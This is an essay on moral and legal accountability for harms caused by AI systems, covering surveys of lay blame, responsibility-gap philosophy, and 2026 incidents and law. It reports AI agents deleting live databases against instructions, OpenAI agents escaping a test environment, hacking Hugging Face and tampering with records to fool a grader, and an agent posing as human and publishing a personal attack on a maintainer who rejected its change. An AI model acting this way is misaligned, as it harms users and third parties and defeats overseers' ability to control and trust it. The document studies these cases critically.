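In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for an accident, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the user and the AI. Each juror judged two of four stories, and 36 per cent gave the AI some fault in at least one. In a story about deleted business data, much like the PocketOS case, 37 per cent of answers gave the AI some fault. The researchers had first taught the jurors what legal fault involves, such as a lack of reasonable care, which may have made them more cautious. The jurors also had to reduce someone else's share to give the AI any fault, whereas people who rate each party separately can blame the AI without blaming anyone else less.

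### Whether people think machines have guilty minds

Lima and colleagues also asked how aware the offender was of its actions. Participants rated machines 0.54 out of 3 on average, and humans 1.92. They mostly doubted that punishing a machine would achieve retribution or deter future offences, although they thought it could learn from its mistakes. They also opposed letting machines own assets or have physical independence, and a court could hardly fine or imprison a machine that had neither. The researchers concluded that people want to punish machines but reject the conditions that would make the punishment possible or effective.

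Stuart and Kneer's participants showed much less doubt about machines' minds, attributing about as much knowledge, and as much desire to pollute, to the robot as to the employee and the company. The ratings of knowledge are weak evidence, because the story stated whether Jarvis knew. But the researchers also asked whether Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, "had information" or "was aware". If participants had been speaking loosely about the robot, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings, but they did not. However, they did not have to choose between the four descriptions and could agree with all of them.

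Carro and Lagnado's participants rated how well each party could foresee the outcome. An AI that chose to hack accounts scored 69 out of 100, and one that a user had ordered to hack them scored 52. The gap is odd because an AI ordered to hack should be able to foresee the hacking at least as well as one that chose to. Participants may have decided whom to blame first and then credited that party with foresight. If so, ratings of a machine's mind partly result from blaming it, and cannot show that people checked for a guilty mind before assigning blame.

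The mock jurors' blame also had little connection with whether they thought AI could plan or feel. The share of fault they gave the AI correlated only weakly with how much capacity they thought AI systems had for self-control and planning (0.12) or for pain and pleasure (0.11), and neither correlation was clearly different from zero. Two-thirds rated AI's capacity for pain and pleasure at zero. But the questions were about the AI systems they used every day, which they may have thought less capable than the ones in the stories. According to Carro and Lagnado, a 2024 study by Joo found that people who perceive a mind in an AI system blame it more.

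Many people who blame AI systems therefore probably don't think the systems can suffer. If Gideon Rosen is right that resentment includes the thought that an offender deserves to suffer, these people are either inconsistent or feeling something other than resentment.

People respond to the reasons a machine gives. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* describes three experiments with 3,596 participants, in which a robot had to break one norm to follow another. Participants disapproved less when the robot cited the norms and values it had upheld than when it only explained its action, even if they disagreed with what it did. This resembles treating the robot as answerable, though a justification can reassure people even if it isn't the actual reason for what the robot did.

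### Whether blaming the machine protects the humans

In the bombing story, participants held the commander more responsible for sending an AI pilot than for sending a human one, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations depending on the country. But they held him less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bombs. The average for pilot and commander together was about the same in both versions, so the AI took some of the responsibility that people would otherwise have assigned to a human. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) measured punishment and found that superiors could evade more of it by delegating to a machine than to a person.

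How much people blame a human also depends on who else is in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had neglected safety, participants blamed the user less but judged the AI about as harshly as before. In another study, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. A more detailed description of the machine does not seem like a reason to hold the user less responsible.

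Other reductions in human responsibility may be justified. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 adults aged 18 to 35 about a bad legal decision. When the AI only organised documents, the human reviewer's responsibility averaged 5.56 out of 7. When the AI did most of the analysis, it averaged 3.87, and the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76. But the reviewer in the second case also had less authority and fewer chances to intervene, so participants may have been applying the principle that responsibility requires control. The study is poorly documented, and the researchers could not establish why they had left out 18 potential participants.

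Companies often describe their AI systems as agents, as in "Gemini can understand, explain and generate high-quality code". Petersen and Almor tested whether such language shifts responsibility by describing a chatbot, Dr. A.I., as either an agent or a tool. Students with little experience of AI held the chatbot more responsible when it was described as an agent. In the researchers' statistical model, the agent wording also lowered the responsibility assigned to the company. This result is weak, because the company's raw average rating was slightly higher with the agent wording (72) than with the tool wording (69).

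An AI system is not a legal person, so a court cannot find it at fault. After mock jurors had divided the fault in a case with the AI included, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues told them to divide it again without the AI. Three jurors had first given the victim of a leaked manuscript 10 per cent, the company that deployed the AI 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. One of them moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another raised the victim's share to 25 per cent and the user's to 45, and lowered the company's to 30. Where courts reduce compensation in proportion to the victim's fault, that juror's change would cost a victim with a $100,000 loss another $15,000.

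When the AI was excluded, some of its share of the fault went to the victim or the user in 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI. Part of this is arithmetic, because everyone's percentage rises if the remaining shares are scaled up to 100. After allowing for that, the researchers still found extra fault for the victim or user in 27 per cent of answers. Some of these changes may be random, since no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI included both times.

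*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites a study of equally severe crashes in which people blamed automation and its designers more than they blamed human drivers. They also thought the victims of automation deserved more compensation, so blaming a machine does not always reduce what people think victims should receive.

### What lay blame can establish

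The claim that accountability requires responsibility is about when blame is appropriate, so people's willingness to blame machines cannot refute it directly, except on Strawsonian views that take a community's practice to determine when blame is appropriate. But that willingness could show that philosophers have misdescribed the ordinary concept of accountability.

The best evidence for this comes from Lima and colleagues, whose participants wanted to punish machines that they considered barely aware of what they were doing. Participants' reluctance to give machines assets or independence matters less, because someone can think a robot deserves punishment without wanting it to have either, and awareness is closer to what the precondition claim requires. However, participants' wish to punish humans was also stronger than the awareness they attributed to those humans. People often blame a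 careless person who did not realise the danger, which is consistent with the claim if that person should have realised it. Participants may have thought of the machines in the same way.

People may also accept the claim but be wrong about machines. In Petersen and Almor's study, students with less experience of AI held the chatbot more responsible (a correlation of −0.29), though the students rated their own experience and most had very little. Kneer and Christen suggest that people may overuse Dennett's intentional stance and blame systems without really thinking that the systems have intentions. John Danaher argues that the desire for retribution creates a "retribution gap" when nobody deserves the blame. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that this desire cannot justify retributive punishment, and that people should take responsibility for how they handle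 it.

People might also use "responsible" loosely, to mean only that the machine caused the harm. Kneer and Christen tried to prevent this by asking about causal responsibility before moral responsibility, and the average answers to the two questions differed. Some mock jurors seemed to back away from blaming the AI once they had to think about liability. One moved the AI's share to its maker and wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." But the instructions had just ruled out assigning fault to the AI, so we can't tell from this remark what the juror had meant by blaming it earlier.

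Participants may also have believed what the stories said about the machines. Kneer and Christen's AI pilot was "fully capable of taking its own decisions", and Stuart and Kneer's robot could take "his own decisions" and, in some versions, knew about the pollution. Anyone who accepts these descriptions can blame the machine without rejecting the precondition claim or being mistaken about real AI systems. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* found that the pattern of responsibility ratings changed when researchers removed mental-state language from the stories and clarified the question.

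Much of the evidence fits the view that people apply roughly the same conditions for blame to machines as to humans. They blamed Jarvis the robot much less when it did not know about the pollution, and blamed the hacking AI less when it was following orders. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports two studies in which violating a norm increased blame by a similar amount for humans and machines. A more direct test would be to tell participants that an AI system understood nothing about the harm it caused and could not have learned to avoid it. If they still blamed the system, and not just its makers, that would be much stronger evidence against the claim that people treat responsibility as a precondition for accountability.

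## Which humans are accountable when an AI system breaks a norm

If today's AI agents are not responsible for what they do, anyone they harm has to look for a responsible person or company instead. The rental business that lost its bookings when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database has several candidates. But some philosophers doubt that this search always succeeds. Their worry comes from three claims:

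1. Whenever an AI system seriously breaks a norm, someone is accountable for it.
2. Nobody is accountable for a violation unless they are responsible for it.
3. AI systems sometimes seriously break norms without anyone being responsible.

Each claim is plausible, but they cannot all be true. Here, "accountable" means morally accountable. An AI system "breaks a norm" if its conduct falls short of a standard, as the deletion did, whether or not norms can bind software. Anyone who keeps the claim that accountability requires responsibility must either find someone responsible or accept that sometimes nobody is accountable.

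### How a gap could arise

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory changes the rules by which it behaves.
3. So neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do.
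4. So neither of them is responsible for what it does.

Matthias thought that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine answers for its defects and the operator answers for how they use it. He argued that neither has enough control over a learning machine to answer for what it does. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or face harms that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover.

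The argument depends on what people have to be able to predict. Nobody could have predicted the exact command that erased PocketOS's data, but the companies involved could foresee harm of that kind, because Replit's agent had deleted a live database against instructions nine months earlier. Being able to foresee the kind of harm is normally enough for responsibility. For example, someone who leaves a loaded gun in a nursery is responsible if a child fires it, even if they couldn't have known which child would pick it up.

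Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion by elimination in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who could be responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system will make some choices that they neither intended nor could predict. The commander sent the weapon into battle but did not choose its targets, so blaming him becomes less fair as weapons become more autonomous. Sparrow thought that responsible agents must be open to punishment, and the weapon cannot be punished because it cannot suffer.

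Sparrow also held that a war is fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. But he dismisses the commander's responsibility too quickly, because the commander still chooses to use a weapon whose targets nobody can predict.

### Tracing responsibility back to an earlier decision

A driver who is too drunk to steer is still responsible for hitting a cyclist, because he was sober when he decided to drink before driving. Philosophers call this *tracing*. With AI, tracing leads from the moment when nobody was in control back to earlier decisions to build, sell or deploy the system, or to connect it to valuable data. Himmelreich similarly argues that a commander can control the risk of harm, if not the weapon.

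Tracing works only if the earlier decision meets the conditions of responsibility. The people who made it must have been able to foresee roughly this kind of harm. For them to deserve blame for the harm, the decision must also have been unreasonable given the risk. Suppose a hospital adopts a diagnostic system after careful trials show that it misses fewer tumours than doctors do. The system then misses a tumour that any doctor would have seen. The hospital knew the system would make some mistakes, but it was right to adopt it, so its decision deserves no blame.

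Responsibility can also seem to disappear when many people each make a small, reasonable decision. For example, an engineer might accept a rare error because a colleague's monitoring should catch it, while the colleague sets the monitoring to ignore rare errors because it would otherwise raise constant false alarms. If List is right that companies can be responsible in addition to their members, the company may be to blame for failing to check how the two decisions interacted. But a company can also take every reasonable precaution and still cause harm. It is then in much the same position as the careful lorry driver who kills a child.

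### Too many people who owe an answer

Kiener thinks careful people in this position still owe the victims an answer. He argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, because strict moral answerability requires no fault.

Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, speeds up when its sensors detect a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet surfaces. One foggy day, the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, the car accelerates, the tyres slip and the car crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against crashes, so Kiener considers each of them answerable.

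If two people contribute to a crash, each is answerable for all of it, not half. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in denying that responsibility is divided into shares that shrink as more people are involved. Someone who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to answer, but still has one. An engineer whose backup system would have failed but was never used has nothing to answer for, because the system played no part in causing the crash.

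On this view, Crane, Railway, Anysphere and Anthropic may all owe PocketOS's customers an answer, if each had an obligation to guard against such losses. Kiener thinks this creates a dilemma, because there may be too many answerable people to hold all of them to account, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

The dilemma seems less severe when companies answer on behalf of their staff, since a victim does not need to hear from every engineer. It is also not arbitrary to start with whoever had the most control or knows the most about what happened. Kiener himself accepts that it may be appropriate to approach the people with the most responsibility first.

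His own suggestion is that someone in a suitable position can *take* responsibility by declaring that they do. Since that person was already answerable, the declaration only gives others permission to demand answers, so that doing so is not unjust. If Anysphere's chief executive made such a declaration, PocketOS's customers could direct their questions to him without explaining why they chose him. But this only works if someone volunteers, and people have less reason to volunteer the more they stand to lose.

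Critics can also object that a gap in blame remains, however many people give answers. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. He doubts that we would need blame if we had a fair and workable practice of demanding answers, except where the answers reveal that someone was at fault. This is persuasive when everyone was careful, but harder to accept in Sparrow's case, where the families of the dead soldiers might reasonably regard an explanation as too little. Still, if everyone involved was careful, the families' wish to blame someone does not make anyone blameworthy.

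### Whether a gap would matter

The philosopher Peter Königs questions the claim that someone must always be accountable. In "Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps" (2022), he argues that those who worry about responsibility gaps need to say more precisely when these gaps occur and why they would be bad. He tries to allay two concerns, one about the consequences of gaps and the other about the ethics of war.

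A legal duty to pay for the damage its AI systems cause gives a company a reason to be careful, whether or not it is morally responsible. This addresses the concern that companies will be careless if nobody is responsible for what their systems do. In the case of war, suppose that an autonomous weapon would kill far fewer civilians than human soldiers do. An army that refused to use it, so that someone would be responsible for every death, would be accepting more civilian deaths.

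People already accept that nobody is to blame for some terrible events, such as a death from an unforeseeable reaction to a medicine. A harm that an AI system causes despite everyone's care may be similar. Königs's doubt is less convincing when a company could have kept enough control to be responsible but chose not to. That responsibility gap would matter even if the company paid for all the damage, because the company would have avoided blame by choosing not to keep control.

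Insisting that someone must be accountable also carries a risk. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that people may blame whichever human was closest to the machine. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a human operator in a *moral crumple zone* absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

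One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators, believing the valve was closed, made the accident worse, and many people blamed human error. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Elish argues that people's ideas of responsibility had not changed as control shifted to automated systems, though she does not claim that the operators and pilots did everything right.

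A company could create a moral crumple zone by requiring an employee to approve every command an AI agent proposes. If the agent proposes hundreds a day, the employee cannot examine them all, but she will be on record as having approved the one that deletes the database. The precondition claim explains why blaming her would be wrong. It also gives a reason to be cautious about taking responsibility, since a company might pressure a junior employee to volunteer.

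### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem that is meant to show when a gap is unavoidable. It concerns groups in which people and AI systems influence one another in a loop. In one example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which makes recommendations to a physician, who sends new information back to the diagnostic model. For each type of outcome, every member of the group receives a share of responsibility between 0 and 1. The shares must satisfy four axioms:

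- *Attributability*: an agent has a share only if its action affects the probability of the outcome.
- *Foreseeability Bound*: an agent's share is no larger than the probability with which it could predict the outcome, given what it did and knew.
- *Non-Vacuity*: at least one agent's share reaches some minimum.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

The autonomy of each AI system is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest autonomy of any AI system in the loop, and let *c* be the number of members in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the loop produces some outcomes that no member can predict with a probability above 1 − *a*, and that nobody outside the loop affects. By the Foreseeability Bound, the members'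 shares then total at most *c*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires a total of 1, so the axioms conflict whenever

*a* > 1 − 1/*c*.

For a loop of three members, the threshold is about 0.67. If *a* is 0.7, each member can have at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so a tenth is assigned to nobody. More audits would not help unless they also made the AI systems less autonomous.

None of the paper's three worked examples is above the threshold. The hospital's AI systems score 0.175 and those of a financial trading firm score 0.621, while a system for drafting government policy has no loop. The trading firm crosses the threshold only when Tibebu and Shemtaga raise its systems' autonomy to 0.7. They tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that this checks only the model's consistency, not whether real groups resemble it.

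Several of the assumptions are unrealistic. Completeness requires shares of responsibility to add up to 1, but they don't have to if Carol and Dan are each fully answerable for the crash. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend Completeness by citing joint and several liability, but that rule fits Kiener's view better because it lets a victim claim the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers.

The Foreseeability Bound has a counterexample. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills her. He could foresee only a one-in-six chance of her death, so the bound would limit his share of the responsibility to a sixth. But he is plainly responsible for all of it, because he took a risk he had no right to take. A company that deploys a dangerously unpredictable AI agent could be responsible for the same reason.

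The limit on what members can predict is also doubtful. A trader may be unable to predict any of an AI system's trades but still know that it loses money nine days out of ten. She can then foresee that it will probably lose money on a given day, however autonomous it is.

The proof leaves out developers because it takes the behaviour of everyone in the loop as given. Someone who trained the diagnostic model and then moved to another job is outside the loop, so she has no share. But she helped determine how the model behaves, and tracing would lead directly to her.

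Finally, the axioms allow AI systems to bear shares of responsibility. The hospital's loop consists of two AI models and one physician. If the models cannot be responsible, the physician must bear all the responsibility, but the Foreseeability Bound limits her share to 0.825. The rest would belong to no one, even though the loop's autonomy is far below the level at which such gaps are supposed to begin. In a loop with only one human, any autonomy at all would create a gap. This is a reason to think that the axioms are too strict, not that such gaps are everywhere.

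The theorem shows that if an institution divides responsibility into shares and caps each person's share by what that person could predict, some responsibility will sometimes be assigned to no one. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to groups instead. They note that the impossibility disappears if a group is responsible whenever the group as a whole caused the outcome.

### Being responsible for a gap

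In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) study gaps with a simpler definition of responsibility. They count people as responsible for a bad outcome if they could have guaranteed that it would not happen, whatever anyone else did. They take the idea from Harry Frankfurt's principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, though Frankfurt stated the principle to attack it, with cases like that of Zappa and the demon.

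One of their examples is a vote on whether to spare an innocent prisoner on death row. In many US states, both a clemency board and the governor must support clemency, and the board votes first.

| Board | Governor | Result | Who could have guaranteed that the prisoner lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes | Opposes | Execution | Nobody |
| Opposes | Supports | Execution | Nobody |
| Supports | Opposes | Execution | The governor |
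| Supports | Supports | The prisoner lives | Not applicable |

By this definition, nobody is responsible for the execution if the board opposes clemency. The board could not have guaranteed that the prisoner would live, because the governor might have refused clemency. The governor could not stop the execution once the board had voted.

*Higher-order* responsibility can address this gap. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) introduced the idea of a gap at these higher levels. The board could not guarantee that the prisoner would live, but it could have guaranteed that there would be no gap. If it had supported clemency, either the prisoner would have lived or the governor would have been responsible for the death. The board is therefore *second-order* responsible, meaning it is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov,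 2025) proves that when *n* agents each act once, in a fixed order and knowing what earlier agents did, someone is always responsible at level *n* or below. It also shows that checking whether a given level is enough can be computationally very hard in large systems.

The rules of a procedure can determine in advance which outcomes someone will be responsible for. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) describes a missile launch that a president must authorise and two officers must carry out by turning their keys. Any of the three can stop the launch, so all three are responsible if it goes ahead. But none of them can guarantee a launch, so nobody is responsible if it doesn't happen.

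Jiang and Naumov also give the example of a conference. A reviewer who neglects a paper is responsible, but if the chair never assigned the paper to anyone, the chair is second-order responsible. A company that lets AI agents work without putting anyone in charge of them is in the chair's position.

With AI, who is responsible depends on whether the system counts as one of the agents. Suppose an executive deploys an AI coding system, which then deletes a database. If the system counts, it is responsible, because it had the option of not running the command. If it does not count, the executive is responsible, because refusing to deploy it would have guaranteed that it deleted nothing. The definition doesn't determine which is right, because it requires only that an agent has options, not that it understands moral reasons.

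It also leaves out what people know. The nurse with the mislabelled vial could have prevented the overdose by not giving the injection, so she would count as responsible. Closing a gap in this sense therefore does not give anyone a reason to blame the person who closes it, but it does help identify whose decision left a procedure without anyone in control.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Two incidents in 2026 show why it matters whether people can find the company or person behind an AI system. In July, news emerged that OpenAI models had escaped an internal test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's employees had not directed the intrusion and did not know about it for several days. Lopez (2026) writes in *The OpenAI hacking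 case shows corporate liability can work* that about 700 agents took part while trying to do well on a test whose tasks were often impossible, and that they also tried to tamper with their own records to fool the automated grader.

OpenAI soon began to answer for the incident, though not fully. It told Fortune (2026) that it was reviewing what had happened with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions by saying that the company was still investigating. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, met OpenAI executives and asked them to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defence.

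More powerful forums followed. On 29 September, a non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in California, seeking a court order to prevent further intrusions (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI said the suit had no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. The state of California sued the company on 16 November.

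This is institutional accountability in Bovens's sense, with an actor, several forums and possible consequences. Nobody had to establish first that OpenAI was morally responsible. Whether it was morally responsible depends largely on tracing. LASST alleges that OpenAI disabled safeguards against hacking and gave the agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. If so, people at OpenAI made decisions that greatly increased the risk, and not having chosen the target is a poor excuse.

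The law on hacking is less clear. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed out that hacking is an offence only if done knowingly, and that OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the intrusion "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". If a court required knowledge and found that only the agents had anything like it, the law would have a gap much like the one Matthias described.

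Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents "rogue". They argue that investigators who concentrate on how the models behaved, rather than on how managers set up the tests, may end up building the company's defence for it. The developers' responsibility depends on whether they should have foreseen what the agents did. "Rogue" may be a fair description of agents that did something their developers had not asked for, but it leaves that question open.

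### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run an AI assistant on their own computers. When Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's maintainers, rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him.

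Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) use the case in *No One to Blame* to study how accountability fails. The agent passed as a human across several websites, including its own blog. OpenClaw's default settings encouraged this with a template that includes the words "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." For more than a week, nobody could identify the person operating it. The agent posted an apology but immediately kept submitting changes to other projects. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked to its blog rather than to his own account.

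Delangue could meet OpenAI's executives, and California could sue the company as a legal entity. Shambaugh could deal only with the agent, which lost nothing by apologizing, and the apology apparently changed little. The open-source community acted as a forum, but it could impose few consequences on someone it could not find.

Nguyen and colleagues call such a situation *constitutive unaccountability*, meaning that no available actor can explain the conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. They drew on 15 research papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals from technical, legal and other backgrounds to list 20 conditions that produce it. They then turned each condition into a question and applied them to OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and a security analysis.

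They found 17 of the 20 conditions. For example, OpenClaw depends on a chain of developers, model providers and plug-in authors, and its licence disclaims all liability. Nobody could reconstruct why the agent wrote the attack, and it published it too quickly for anyone to intervene. The three they did not detect were people deferring to the AI system's judgement, claims that AI is too complex to govern, and the pursuit of profit at the expense of accountability.

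The count of 17 conditions makes the case look more hopeless than it was. Some of them, such as lacking legal personhood and being unable to learn from punishment, are also true of OpenAI's agents, but they did not stop anyone from questioning OpenAI. One interviewee similarly said that if a dog bites you, you sue its owner. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that they examined only one system, which was unusually autonomous.

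Their central claim is that accountability is impossible in such cases "regardless of effort", but this applies only while the arrangements stay the same. They accept that clearer duties or new laws could remove many of the conditions that make it impossible. In the matplotlib case, the main obstacle was that nobody knew who the operator was, which is different from a responsibility gap. Whoever set the agent up and let it publish under its own name was probably answerable for the attack, and perhaps to blame for it, even while nobody could find them.

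A requirement to register agents could help with this problem. Lopez, who runs an advocacy group called the AI Rights Institute, describes the Agent Name Service, a project the Linux Foundation launched in November 2026 to let people trace an agent to whoever launched it, much as they can look up who is behind a website. Lopez also imagines an agent that has copied itself to a server it pays for and no longer belongs to anyone. Nobody has documented such an agent, and registration would do little to stop one. If anyone could identify its creator, that person might still be responsible for launching it.

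### The law at the end of 2026

Moral accountability may require responsibility, but the law can require someone to pay compensation without it, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrongdoing. Courts and legislatures can therefore decide who must pay without resolving the philosophical dispute. However, the rules on AI still often depend on whether a company was at fault.

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow applications after the journey, and the airline refused to refund the difference. It argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer.

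British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument on 14 February 2024. It took the argument to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts. It fits the claim that responsibility is a precondition for accountability, because the airline had to pay for its own negligence and not for a fault of the chatbot.

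California has since barred a similar defence. Under Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that it was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

AB 316 therefore removes an excuse without creating a new kind of liability. OpenAI could not defeat a damages claim just by saying that its agents acted on their own, but the plaintiff would still have to prove everything else the claim requires. A company could also still use a version of Matthias's argument, by saying that nobody could have foreseen what its system would do. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a federal AI Agent Accountability Act, which Lopez says would make companies liable when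 their agents hack into other people's systems.

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, manufacturers must pay for some kinds of harm caused by defective products even if they were not at fault. Software, including AI, counts as a product. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive entered into force in December 2024. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

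The directive would not have helped the victims of any of the incidents described here. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. PocketOS, its customers and Hugging Face are all businesses. Shambaugh is an individual, but the directive does not cover damage to reputation. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

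The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The Commission did not expect governments and the European Parliament to agree on the proposal, so it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it, and formally did so that October. A European business whose data an AI agent deletes must therefore still rely on its contracts and on national law. National law will usually require the business to show what a company did wrong and how that led to the deletion.

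## Holding the AI system itself accountable

Lopez points out that corporate liability does not cover an AI agent that nobody owns. It also helps little when nobody can find the owner. Several lawyers and computer scientists have therefore proposed that the AI system itself should pay, explain its conduct or lose something when it causes harm. Most do not claim that the system would be morally responsible. If the precondition claim is true, their proposals cannot make a system that is not morally responsible morally accountable, but some might make it accountable in the institutional sense.

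### Personhood for agents without owners

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, and the agent keeps running for years before it causes harm. They expect such cases to become common, partly because some people will hide their control of an agent behind anonymous shell companies. A law requiring every agent to have an identifiable owner would not help the victims of an agent whose owner has died or disappeared.

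Some proposals for holding an AI system itself accountable are modeled on maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is in another country or hidden behind several companies, so courts allow claimants to sue the ship, without requiring anyone to believe that it is conscious. If nobody comes to defend the ship, the court can seize it and sell it to pay the claim.

Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community can assign separately. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017 because of its place in the lives and traditions of the local Māori people, not because anyone had shown that it could think. An AI agent with no owner might have a duty to pay for damage but no right to vote. It would also need what they call an address, a registered identity that lets victims find it and courts act against it.

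Some of the sanctions that Leibo and colleagues suggest are financial. Under Roman law, an owner could give a slave a fund called a *peculium* to trade with, and the owner's liability for that business was limited to the value of the fund. An AI agent might similarly have to deposit capital or buy insurance before it could trade. A registrar could also cancel the registration of an agent that caused harm, and the companies that supply AI models would then refuse to serve it. Leibo and colleagues compare this to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender. Other agents that kept dealing with the deregistered agent would risk sanctions too.

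Leibo and colleagues set aside the question of whether an agent has intentions or feelings. If a will named an AI system as executor, they argue, the system would need to be faithful to the dead person's values and hard to manipulate, but it wouldn't matter whether it was conscious. Those are good criteria for choosing an executor, but if the executor cheated the heirs, the heirs might also wonder whether to resent it, and the answer would depend on why it had acted as it did. Leibo and colleagues hold that all personhood, including moral personhood, is a status that communities confer. But a community can put something on trial, as with the rats of Autun, without making it a fitting target of blame.

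*Artificial Persons* (2026) asks what an AI system would have to be like to qualify as a person. It emphasises two moral powers described by the philosopher John Rawls: the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. It finds today's systems "deeply inconstant" and considers it fanciful that they could pursue a conception of the good as a human being does over a lifetime. On this view, registering an agent would make it possible to locate but would not make it a person in the sense that matters for blame.

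### Software that gives an account of itself

Cranefield and Oren ask what a software agent would need to take part in accountability, both by explaining itself and by demanding explanations from others. In their main example, robots from several countries are helping after an earthquake. A robot delivering supplies gives way to a rescue robot on a narrow route, then meets an obstacle that is not on its map. It arrives hours late, and the wounded people waiting for it are in much worse condition.

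The human operator asks the delivery robot why it did not take a more direct route, and then why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its rules allow such a request only if its map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for every robot and sends a large drone with the supplies.

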